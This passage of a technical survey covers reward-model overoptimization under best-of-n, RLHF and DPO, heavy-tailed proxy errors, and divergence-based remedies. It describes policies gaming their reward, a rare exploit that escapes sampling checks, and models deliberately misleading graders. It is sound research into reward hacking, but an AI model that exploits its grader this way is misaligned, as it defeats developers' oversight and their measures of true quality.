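Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The rise and fall is therefore well established here, but we can't tell from these data which formula is correct.

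Model size had a clear effect this time. The smallest model moved furthest from its starting policy under the same constraints and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result on policy size, because they kept the reward model fixed. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other.

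These methods decline even though they never use a reward model to score the policy's new outputs. Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to how little the training data constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. DPO's loss is then lowest whenever training has changed the probabilities of those two by the same factor. This can be true of a policy that splits its probability between them, but also of one that gives nearly all of it to the third response, which was never compared with either. In a small simulated task with one preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

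The models also learned simple shortcuts. The smaller the model, the more closely its implied reward followed response length. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline, so the models also exploited other features.

### Does the pattern depend on the gold reward model?

The rise and fall could in principle be an artifact of using one network to evaluate another. Coste and colleagues reproduced it with openly available models, a different gold reward model with 7 billion parameters, and best-of-n sampling with n up to 12,500. In some experiments they also mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement among annotators. Their gold reward still came from a network, so the reproduction shows only that the result doesn't depend on OpenAI's models.

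Mathematics problems provide a better check, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one, without a learned gold model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies best-of-n to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using several reward models to choose among the answers. As n increases, performance rises and then falls. The policy stays the same throughout, so the fall must come from the reward models choosing wrong answers over right ones.

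Lambert's *Over Optimization* describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a set of human preference comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of the two models. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. The two models were trained on the same kind of data and probably shared many mistakes, so this test would tend to miss some overoptimization.

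*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies selection outside language, in models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. As the number of candidate actions grows, selection increasingly favours those whose predicted scores are too high.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) replaced the usual reward model with a language model that gives written verdicts. They trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to imitate a 32-billion-parameter gold judge of short stories. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned in writing first. They then used each judge to train policies with a version of DPO that keeps generating new pairs of stories from the current policy.

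The judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight matched settings they produced policies with a lower peak gold rating. Their policies also lost more after the peak, an average of 130 points on the Elo scale (the rating system used in chess) against 60 for the others. On the usual Elo scale, a 130-point drop means the gold judge would prefer the peak version's stories to the final version's about 68 percent of the time, and a 60-point drop means about 59 percent. Accuracy on a fixed set of examples therefore poorly predicts how well a judge withstands optimization.

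The same experiment gives a reason to be careful with gold ratings. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories a policy wrote at its highest-rated point began with the same line. Human readers would presumably tire of this, but the gold judge still rated the stories highly. Raychev and colleagues also had a different, larger model compare the best policies from the two kinds of judge, and its preferences were too evenly divided to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

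Their results also include a case where less constraint was better, with the smallest of five values of β producing the highest gold rating. Those policies had probably not moved far enough from the starting policy for the decline to begin. Raychev and colleagues do not use the surviving KL measurements from those runs, which had been smoothed, to fit a curve or recommend a safe distance.

### Does the true reward have to fall?

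Optimizing an imperfect proxy does not always reduce the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overstates every response's reward by the same amount. This proxy still ranks the responses correctly, so best-of-n keeps improving the true reward.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible patterns for the true reward as n grows: it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their theorem, which is meant to apply to any bounded true reward, rules out a curve that turns more than once. They describe reward hacking as inevitable for best-of-n and similar methods, but the theorem allows the true reward to rise throughout.

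That claim is too strong. Suppose, for example, that true reward is 1 for responses whose proxy scores are in the top 10 percent of the starting policy's responses but not the top 1 percent, 1 for those in the top 0.01 percent, and 0 for all others. The average true reward then rises from 0.09 for a single draw to 0.70 for best-of-20, falls to 0.06 for best-of-500, and rises again to 0.99 for best-of-50,000.

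The theorem does hold if the true reward itself turns at most once as one moves up the proxy's ranking. Writing r(u) for the average true reward at percentile rank u, the slope of the best-of-n curve is

∫ r′(u) uⁿ (−ln u) du,

where r′ is the slope of r and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The slope at each n is therefore a weighted sum of the slopes of r, and the weight moves towards the highest ranks as n grows. If r changes direction once, the curve can change direction at most once. Trained reward models may often satisfy this condition, which would help explain why the measured averages are so regular. But developers who see a steady rise up to some n can't infer from it what r does at ranks that their samples have hardly reached.

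### How much data does a given distance need?

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but could not find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad and colleagues propose that the best achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Their two upper limits, one from the budget and one from the data, suggest this form. They also show that a simple procedure comes close to this rate. It compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, ranks the responses, and picks the best of a random subset whose size depends on the budget. For large budgets, this achieves a gain of about σ√(2 min(K, ln(p√(2M)))), where p is again the fraction of responses relevant to a prompt.

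To test the formula, they sampled responses from a model with 4 billion parameters and had the gold model compare 300 pairs for each of up to 1,000 prompts. This let them vary M from 600 to 300,000. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt. For every M, they tried many values of n up to 8,192, which corresponds to about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold reward.

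For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0 percent for log M, 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M. These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They hardly distinguish √log M from log M, because √log M rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole range, where the two are almost proportional. With exact labels, √log M fitted better for the two larger proxies by a statistically significant margin. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

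Replacing best-of-n with the exponential reweighting that is optimal under a KL penalty gave similar results. The experiment reweighted the same pools of 8,192 responses and involved no policy training or human preferences.

They advise increasing the budget in line with log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons and a larger one risks overoptimization. Collecting ten times as many comparisons therefore raises the suggested budget by only 2.3 nats. With p = 0.1, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it from 8.0 to 10.3 nats, and the limit on the gain rises by about 13 percent.

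This is more useful for adjusting a budget than for choosing one, since nobody knows p for a real dataset. Even with p = 0.1 and 300,000 comparisons, the gain that Aouad and colleagues can guarantee stops growing at about 4.3 nats, well short of the suggested 10.3. Their theory also doesn't predict that true reward will decline. Its ideal proxy equals the expected true reward given the comparisons, so raising the proxy score can't lower the true reward on average, and any excess budget would be wasted. The theory leaves out the ways a trained network differs from that ideal, and the risk of harm comes from those differences.

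### A decline well before the maximum

These measurements count against the premise that a proxy does harm only when an optimizer reaches its maximum or comes very close. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments, the gold reward was already falling within 10 nats of the starting policy. The highest-scoring text that a language model could produce is usually much further away. A 200-token text would be 139 nats away if the starting policy gave each token a probability of one half, and a less probable text would be even further. The harmful responses didn't have to be strange, because best-of-n picks only from responses that the starting policy generated.

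A system therefore isn't necessarily safe from Goodhart's law just because it doesn't compute an argmax. However, true reward declines gradually. In the formulas, it loses all its gain only at several times the KL divergence at which it peaks, whereas an argmax agent in the theorems goes straight to the worst trade-off its proxy allows. Over the measured range, the curves look more like the smooth, growing error of a simplified model than a sudden change of regime.

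The experiments are a weak test of whether the eventual loss could be catastrophic, because the responses were short texts that nobody acted on and the gold reward was averaged over many prompts. If one response in 100,000 gave instructions that led to a disaster, that average would hardly change. Gao and colleagues note that the b term implies an unlimited loss if optimization continues forever, but nobody has checked the formula at such large distances. The loss might level off, or it might grow much faster than the formula predicts once a policy can deliberately mislead its grader.

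## At the same proxy score, does gradient descent exploit the proxy more than random sampling?

People usually picture "n bits of optimization" as drawing 2ⁿ random candidates and keeping the best one. Best-of-n works this way, but gradient descent doesn't. In 2019 Garrabrant asked whether this picture is misleading, that is, whether local search and random sampling yield the same true value when they reach the same proxy score.

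Garrabrant gives the example of two ways to design a rocket. In procedure A, an AI system optimizes designs against written specifications, and people look through its output until they find a design they approve of. In procedure B, the developers also build an accurate model of a human judge, and the system optimizes for both the specifications and the judge's predicted approval. People again look through the results until they approve of one.

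Garrabrant worried more about B. He suspected that approval stays a good guide to human value even when someone selects from a huge number of sampled plans, but that local search would find ways to win approval that do little for the true value. Adversarial examples, images altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them, made him more wary of local search. He acknowledged that he might be underrating the danger of A, because it is hard to imagine how many designs it would have to sample.

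The two procedures differ in more than the search method. In A, nobody has optimized for approval, so it still works as an independent check. B loses this check, and would lose it even if it used random sampling throughout. Garrabrant's proposed experiment isolates the search method. It uses two groups of randomly drawn points and improves each point in the second group with a few steps of local search on a proxy U. It then compares the two groups' average scores on the true function V, counting only points whose U falls in the same narrow, high band.

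Under random sampling, a point with a given proxy score, such as 0.9, has the same expected true value whether it was the best of 100 draws or the only draw. A larger n in best-of-n sampling therefore tends to select points with higher proxy scores, but it doesn't change the relation between proxy score and true value. Local search can change that relation, because the proxy's slope determines where each point ends up.

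### An experiment with small networks

Two researchers who had been at a workshop with Garrabrant ran a version of the experiment and posted the results in reply. Their true function was a neural network with ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, and three hidden layers of ten neurons each. They first trained it on 1,023 random data points, because untrained networks were so smooth and alike that a proxy could learn them too easily. The proxy was a network of the same shape, which they fitted to the true function's values at 50 random points.

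One experiment drew a million random points, then moved each 50 gradient steps up the proxy. The results were averaged over ten runs. At the same proxy score, the optimized points had a lower true value than the random ones, fairly consistently across bands of proxy score. As a check, the gradient steps were replaced with best-of-100 selection, and the difference disappeared, as expected.

They then fitted the proxy to match the true function's gradient (the direction and steepness of its slope) instead of its values at the sampled points. This reversed the result, and the optimized points now had the higher true value.

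A short calculation suggests why. Write the proxy as U = V + W, where W is the error. If the slopes of V and W are unrelated, the real share of what a small gradient step gains is, on average,

|∇V|² / (|∇V|² + |∇W|²).

Random sampling responds to heights instead of slopes. If V and W are uncorrelated, a straight-line fit across random points gives the real share of a higher proxy score as

Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(W)).

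Steep errors therefore mislead local search, while large errors mislead sampling. Suppose the true value is V = √2 sin x, which has a variance of 1 and a mean squared slope of 1. If the error is small but steep, such as W = 0.1 sin 50x, then 99.5 percent of the proxy gain is real under sampling, but only 7 percent is real for the first gradient step. If the error is large but gradual, such as W = 3 sin(x/10), the shares are 18 percent for sampling and 96 percent for the gradient step.

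A proxy fitted to 50 values in ten dimensions probably has many errors like the ripple, because the data hardly constrain its slopes between the points. Cutting each dimension in half divides the space into 1,024 cells, and at least 95 percent of them contain none of the 50 points. Matching gradients removes much of the steep error but leaves errors that build up slowly over long distances. These affect a comparison of distant points more than a short climb.

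The ripple does less damage than you might expect from the 7 percent, because a climber gets stuck on the nearest crest after gaining at most 0.2 of false score. An error must be both steep and tall to do serious damage, and such errors are easier to find when a candidate has many dimensions. Suppose an image has a million pixel values, and slightly changing any one of them changes a classifier's error by a tiny amount g. Changing every pixel in its harmful direction moves the error by 1,000,000g. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 1,000g. Local search can find the harmful combination in one step, but random sampling would almost never find it.

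### Spikes, basins and raw strength

The other replies to Garrabrant disagreed about what the errors of real proxies look like. One pictured spikes of error with narrow tips and broad bases. Random sampling rarely lands on the tip of such a spike, but gradient ascent climbs to it from anywhere on the base. The reply added that local search should still reach higher true values if one compares the best few results of each method instead of results with equal proxy scores. As long as the error is unrelated to the true value, the proxy's slope partly follows the true slope, so the highest-scoring results of local search tend to be on spikes where the true value is also high.

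Another reply doubted that random functions are a useful model, since proxies in practice tend to fail through trade-offs. In an old story, Soviet factories that had to maximize the number of nails made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. Making more nails from the same steel meant making each nail smaller, so the slopes of V and W pointed in opposite directions. When they do, the formula for the gradient step no longer holds, and a step that raises the proxy can lower the true value. Sampling has the same problem, because among factories with the same amount of steel, those that make the most nails make the smallest ones.

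According to a third reply, local search should be safer. Water that flows downhill from a random place in the United States is much more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, although Death Valley is lower. Random sampling would find equal areas of the two equally often. Working rockets probably have many almost-working neighbours that lead to them. A blueprint that spells out a message to manipulate the examiner is more fragile, so few paths should lead to it. This is plausible for an exact message, but persuasion often comes in degrees. If a slightly more confident description wins slightly more approval, local search can improve persuasion step by step as easily as it can improve a rocket.

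Local search may also be more dangerous simply because it reaches higher proxy scores, in which case the two methods might do equal damage at an equal score. Sampling until somebody approves will produce a design that people barely approve of, whereas local search will produce one with very high approval. One commenter inferred from the success of image classifiers that gradient descent can supply between thousands and trillions of bits of optimization. Even 1,000 bits would take about 10³⁰¹ random samples.

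A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture, so one can search for noise that produces a high-scoring picture. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) scored pictures with a classifier and kept the best of many random ones. The pictures became easier to recognize but much less varied, because the classifier judged each picture separately. Ma and colleagues attributed this partly to random sampling searching the whole space of noise. They proposed a local search that starts from one random noise sample, tries several candidates a fixed distance away, moves to the best and repeats. But they did not compare the methods at equal classifier scores, so the local search may exploit the classifier less only because it stays near a random starting point.

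### When the proxy is training error

Another reply to Garrabrant singled out a special case in which researchers can match proxy scores exactly. The candidates are settings of a network's weights, the proxy is performance on the training examples, and the true objective is performance on new examples. In a large network, many different settings can fit the training examples perfectly. Gradient descent finds one of these settings, while the sampling method, Guess & Check, draws random weights until the network fits the examples.

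Experimental results conflict. Chiang and colleagues found that Guess & Check did about as well on new examples as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, ran gradient descent without the usual techniques for improving generalization and compared only networks with zero training error. They found that gradient descent did better, most clearly in wide networks, and pointed to confounding factors in the earlier experiment.

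*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that width and depth can have opposite effects on how well Guess & Check performs. It studies a simplified network that reconstructs a table of numbers from too few measurements. As the network gets wider, Guess & Check eventually does no better on unseen measurements than a random network that ignores the training data, while gradient descent is known to do well. Guess & Check approaches perfect performance as the network gets deeper, at least for linear networks with suitably normalized random weights. *Deep lifts* (2026) extends the positive results for random sampling to deep networks with continuous weights and to noisy labels.

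These results show that local search can do less damage than random sampling at the same proxy score, so there is no general law that it does more. They are weaker evidence about reward models, because the gap between proxy and true objective here is overfitting, which an optimizer that favours simple solutions can reduce. Favouring simple solutions may not help if a reward model consistently overrates long answers, since writing long answers is itself a simple solution.

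### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

The same dispute arose over language models in the comments on Buck Shlegeris (2022), *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*. Shlegeris thought that RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the training against a reward model described in the first section, was no worse than prompting a model or filtering its outputs. A commenter, davidad, disagreed. He argued that human raters make systematic errors, such as preferring an impressive fabrication to "I don't know". Ordinary text that sounds well reasoned tends to be coherent and accurate, and a model that imitates such text keeps some of that correlation. He argued that reinforcement learning pushes the model to break the correlation, whereas filtering selects among outputs that still have it. He classed this as causal Goodhart because training intervenes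 on the process that produces the text.

Shlegeris replied that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty ideally ends at the reweighted starting policy, P*. Like best-of-n, P* keeps the starting policy's relative probabilities for outputs with the same proxy score. The average true value at any exact proxy score is therefore the same under both methods, and both preserve the correlation between proxy score and true value. They differ only in how they spread probability across scores.

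The spread often makes little difference. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* illustrates this with a five-output example in which the two highest-scoring outputs are rare and poor, and the starting policy's average true value is 0.31. Best-of-8 has an average proxy score of 0.776 and a true value of 0.68, and the penalized optimum with the same proxy score has a true value of 0.67. Best-of-64 has a proxy score of 0.933 and a true value of 0.35, compared with 0.36 for the penalized optimum at that proxy score.

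An extreme outlier changes this. In an example from another commenter, LawrenceC, a million normal sentences have rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence has a reward of 100,000. Choosing at random among sentences with rewards above 99 gives the adversarial one about once in 10,000 tries. To keep it that rare, a KL penalty needs a β of about 21,700, and the average reward of the normal sentences then rises only from 50 to 50.04. Capping the reward at 100 would remove the problem. Shlegeris eventually concluded that nobody can tell which method does more damage at a given reward without further assumptions about how the overseer's score relates to true value.

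### When training does not reach the ideal

Erik Jenner, a researcher who took part in the discussion, gave an example of how changing parameters can break a correlation that filtering preserves. Suppose the proxy X and the true value Y are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.7. If we draw 1,000 samples and keep the one with the highest X, it will average 3.24 on X and 2.27 on Y. Training might instead shift the mean of X to 3.24 and leave the mean of Y at 0.

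The KL penalty discourages shifting X without Y. Shifting X alone by 3.24 produces a KL divergence of 10.3 nats, while also shifting Y by 2.27 produces only 5.2. The way to raise the proxy with the smallest penalty therefore preserves the correlation between X and Y. davidad had not realized that InstructGPT's training included a penalty for distance from the starting policy, and he felt slightly better about RLHF when he learned this. But he objected that a weak penalty protects little and a strong one stops the model from learning. LawrenceC answered that choosing a filtering threshold involves the same tradeoff.

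A network may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution. Sam Marks, with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, imagined a model with three parts. The first makes outputs both true and persuasive, the second only makes them true, and the third only makes them persuasive. Training can change how much weight each part gets, but the weights must add up to one. Suppose the weights start equal, and the parts' contributions have averages of 1, 1 and 1.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-8 by persuasiveness then raises average persuasiveness from 0.83 to 1.5 and average truth from 0.67 to 1.0. Reinforcement learning without a penalty gives all the weight to the third part, which also raises average persuasiveness to 1.5 but reduces average truth to zero.

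This example is the clearest case for davidad's view, but it depends on the model having only three parameters. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, replied that with a KL penalty such a mismatch can arise only from limits on what the model can represent. He thought that without a penalty the answer would depend on details of gradient descent, and he did not know which method would do better. Marks also doubted that the example explains the measured declines, because best-of-n never overoptimizes in the example but does in real experiments.

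Gradient training can also deviate from the penalized optimum in a helpful direction. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed simplified policies trained by policy gradient. If the outputs share no features, the push on each output is its current probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. In Gans's three-answer example, the initial push is 0.033 on the good answer and 0.0018 on the trick answer, although the trick answer has the highest score. Under the penalized optimum, by contrast, the trick answer's probability grows by the largest factor from the start.

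Shang and colleagues prove that if a proxy is wrong only about sufficiently improbable outputs, training on it stays close to training on the true reward for a limited time. The longer the training, the less probable these outputs must be. With errors of at most 1, features of length 1 and a tolerance of 1 percent, their total starting probability can be about one in a million for the guarantee to cover one unit of training time, but only one in 24 billion for two units. Because real outputs share features, training that makes long answers more common can also raise the probability of absurdly long answers that it has never sampled.

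*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, yet can give worse results in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. A proxy tested only with best-of-n may therefore behave differently in training.

### Thirty nats or ten trillion samples

LawrenceC pointed out that reinforcement learning finds sentences more than 30 nats from the starting policy "all the time". Best-of-n would need about e³⁰ (roughly 10¹³) samples to reach that distance. At a thousand responses a second, that would take more than 300 years for one prompt. Reinforcement learning is riskier than best-of-n as people use it because it can apply far more optimization.

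It is less clear whether reinforcement learning is riskier than filtering at equal optimization because, as LawrenceC also argued, the best of 10¹³ samples is not obviously safe either. Jenner himself had suspected that filtering may seem safe mainly because nobody filters that hard. His remaining, narrower claim was that 30 nats of reinforcement learning might find a different and worse solution with the same reward. LawrenceC tentatively guessed that training would strengthen both the mechanism for truth and, slightly more, the mechanism for high ratings, with no clear difference from filtering.

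The best evidence from language models suggests that gradient training has no strong tendency to break the correlation between proxy and gold reward. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, gradient training did not produce clearly lower gold reward than random sampling at the same proxy score. But that comparison doesn't extend to proxy scores that only reinforcement learning can reach.

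## Can a policy exploit the proxy while staying close to where it started?

A policy can exploit the proxy while staying close to where it started if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that some policy then earns arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, and study how V changes when a developer raises U under a KL penalty.

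### A thousand units of reward for 0.02 nats

Suppose that an output of the starting policy has an error above t with probability t⁻², for every t above 1. An error above a million then has a probability of 10⁻¹². A new policy could raise the total probability of such outputs to t^(−0.5), which is one in a thousand, and scale everything else down slightly. These outputs have errors of at least t, so they add at least t × t^(−0.5) = t^0.5 to the average proxy reward, or 1,000 units. The KL divergence is slightly below

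t^(−0.5) × ln(t^(−0.5) / t⁻²) = 1.5 t^(−0.5) ln t,

which is about 0.02 nats.

| Error threshold t | Starting probability | New probability | Proxy gain, at least | KL from start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.01 | 100 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| 100,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.003 |

Further down the table, the gain grows without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. Let F(t) be the starting policy's probability of producing an output with error above t. Moving a small probability p onto those outputs gains at least p × t in reward and adds at most about p × (−ln F(t)) nats of divergence. The divergence per unit of reward is therefore at most about −ln F(t)/t. With the tail t⁻², this is 2 ln t/t, which falls towards zero as t grows. Kwa and colleagues' definition of a heavy tail amounts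 to requiring that −ln F(t)/t goes to zero.

For a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, −ln F(t) is about t²/2, so the number of nats needed per unit of gain is about t/2. By the square-root bound from the section on limiting distance, a gain of 1,000 units takes at least 500,000 nats.

The argument also applies to language models. A model generates a text one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so any reweighting of the texts can be produced by some next-token policy.

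If the true value is light-tailed, its average can hardly change at such a small divergence. For a normally distributed V, the same bound allows a change of at most 0.2 standard deviations at 0.02 nats. The policy therefore has an enormous proxy reward and about the same true value as before. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", but that name is stronger than the theorem supports, because the optimization has not necessarily done harm.

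As with the earlier bound on losses, that reassurance fails if a few outputs can do enormous damage. The policy would also be hard to detect by sampling. At a threshold of one million, it behaves unusually once in a thousand responses, so someone who reads 100 of them has a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing unusual.

### What happens when the error is light-tailed

Optimizing the proxy works much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value. The KL-regularized optimum multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). If V and X are independent under the starting policy, they remain independent, and V has the same distribution as if the developer had optimized it directly. Loosening the penalty therefore keeps raising the true value. If V and X are normal with equal variance, as in the earlier example of regressional Goodhart,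 half of the proxy gain is a gain in true value at every β.

Kwa and colleagues' theorem needs a slightly stricter condition than the one they state. The true value is certain to keep rising as β falls to 0 only if the tails are lighter than every exponential. An exponential tail, F(t) = e^(−t), isn't heavy by their definition, but each extra unit of reward adds about one nat of KL divergence, however extreme the output already is. Once β is below 1, the extra reward always exceeds the extra penalty, so the objective has no maximum.

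The same contrast appears without a KL penalty if we keep only the outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. When the score is the sum of a light-tailed true value V and a heavy-tailed error, a very high score is nearly always due to the error. If V is standard normal and the error exceeds any large t with probability t⁻², the average V is about 0.2 among outputs scoring above 10 and about 0.02 among those scoring above 100. With sufficiently light-tailed errors, the average V would grow without limit as the threshold rose.

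Training might not find the policies in the table, which Kwa and colleagues describe as one family of high-scoring policies among others. They think that under a fixed penalty, the reward and the divergence are more likely to both grow, possibly along with the true value.

They are more worried about training runs that hold the KL divergence at a target. In their toy model, the policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it produces an extreme output, and how extreme that output is. Better answers use some of the divergence the target allows. Once extreme outputs supply most of the reward, the policy can score higher by lowering the quality of its ordinary answers and using that divergence to make its extreme outputs more extreme.

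A run that samples a million responses also has only about a one-in-a-million chance of drawing an output with probability 10⁻¹². Training would probably have to reach such outputs indirectly, through more common ones that share their features.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also had Llama 7B-chat generate 16,000 shorter texts, which they scored with Starling. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and calculated the Hill estimator, a statistic based on the largest values that should settle if the tail is heavy.

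Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts both looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because one outlier could indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give this result less weight because a chat model is a far more realistic starting policy than random tokens.

A sample of 16,000 texts gives almost no information about events rarer than one in 16,000, so the paper also reports a direct search for extreme texts using Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method designed to find inputs that break a model's safety training. The best text it found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced this text 1 percent of the time would be 13.35 nats from the starting policy and would gain only 0.019 in average reward, whereas the policy in the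 heavy-tailed example gained 1,000 units by moving 0.02 nats.

The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so a stronger method might find higher scores. A light-tailed reward also doesn't strictly imply a light-tailed error, because heavy tails in V and X could cancel, though Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. For some of their experiments, they had to make the rewards heavy-tailed artificially.

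Catastrophic Goodhart therefore seems unlikely to explain what happens when developers train a chatbot against an ordinary reward model. It is a more serious concern for agents whose reward comes from the outside world. For example, a trading agent's reward might be its profit, and financial returns are heavy-tailed.

### When the error depends on the true value

The measurements are hard to reconcile with the fall in Gao and colleagues' gold reward, because independent, light-tailed error should never make the true value fall. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and true value are dependent, for instance because people dislike the features that earn undeserved reward. They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

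A proxy can be right on average at every level of true value and still fail under strong selection. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the true value V is standard normal, and the error is zero unless V lies between −1 and 1, where it is normal with a standard deviation of 2. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors. The average V among the highest scorers approaches 1 in the limit, not zero as Kwa and colleagues state, because a higher V within the mediocre range still makes a high score more likely. With either limit, selecting harder eventually stops raising the average true value.

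Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out what happens when true value and error are jointly normal and correlated. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X, and c their covariance. Among outputs with a proxy score above a high threshold m, the average true value is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

This is positive whenever V varies more than the error does. It can be negative if the error varies more and tends to be high where V is low. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the true value falls by 0.25 for each unit increase in the threshold.

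But a + c is also the covariance between the proxy and the true value. If it were negative, the proxy would be misleading from the start, and a developer could discover this by comparing its scores with a trustworthy judge's on ordinary samples. Correlation between normal variables therefore cannot make the true reward first rise and then fall. With light-tailed errors, this happens only if the relation between the proxy and the true value changes as scores increase, as in extremal Goodhart.

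Dependence between the error and V does more damage when the error is heavy-tailed. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which V is never negative and averages 1, and large errors tend to accompany low values of V. If the error's tail falls off as t⁻², the average V among outputs scoring above 100 is about 0.0001. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes strong Goodhart effects like this one, where over-optimizing harms the goal, from weak ones, where it is merely useless.

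### Capping the reward

A developer can rule out the exploit in the table by capping the reward of each output. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, a policy within 0.02 nats of the starting policy can raise the average reward by at most 0.2, no matter how the errors are distributed. Researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip changes in the score to this range.

The cap has to apply to each output. If a developer instead caps the average reward and subtracts a KL penalty, a policy can still reach the cap by giving an extreme output very rarely. The KL penalty is then almost zero, so Kwa and colleagues expect the best policies under this objective to have almost no true value.

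Capping also has a drawback when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. A trading agent with capped profits has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. A cap also doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimization. In Gans's three-answer example, every proxy score lies between 0 and 1, and the policy still comes to favor the trick answer when the penalty is weak.

### A distance that counts rare changes more heavily

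Another remedy is to change the measure of distance. KL divergence averages the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x) over the new policy's outputs. In the table's third row, the extreme outputs become a billion times likelier, but the logarithm of a billion is only 20.7, and these outputs occur only one time in a thousand, so they add about 0.02 to the divergence. This is an extreme example of what Gao and colleagues remark on, that a small, well-aimed change can fit within a small KL budget.

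The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)²/Q(x) − 1.

For the same policy, it is about 0.001 × 10⁹, or one million.

This divergence limits how far any average can move. If a quantity has standard deviation σ under the starting policy, its average under the new policy can differ by at most σ√χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to the quantity and P/Q − 1. The bound requires only that the quantity have finite variance. This includes heavy-tailed errors with tail t⁻³, but narrowly excludes those with tail t⁻².

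Zhang and colleagues place both measures in the family of Rényi divergences, which have an adjustable order. As the order approaches 1, the divergence approaches the KL divergence. At order 2 it equals ln(1 + χ²), and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest ratio P(x)/Q(x), the ratio that a quantilizer limits. Limiting a higher-order divergence can work for heavier tails.

In the earlier comparison with quantilizers, a KL limit of 2.3 nats let the probability of a harmful action rise from one in a million to about 20 percent, while a quantilizer kept it to one in 100,000. An order-2 limit of the same size lets it rise to about 0.3 percent.

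Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting Rényi divergence bounds the rise in proxy reward when the reward has a heavy tail of the form e^(−t^θ), with θ below 1. The bound doesn't guarantee that the true value goes up.

### Staying where the comparisons are informative

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives a different reason for preferring chi-squared, which is that a reward model is unreliable on responses that seldom appear in its training comparisons. The paper assumes that rewards are bounded. If the model's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's responses is ε, its average error on a new policy's responses is at most ε√C, up to a constant. C, the coverage coefficient, is the average of P(x)/Q(x) over the new policy's responses, and it equals 1 + χ².

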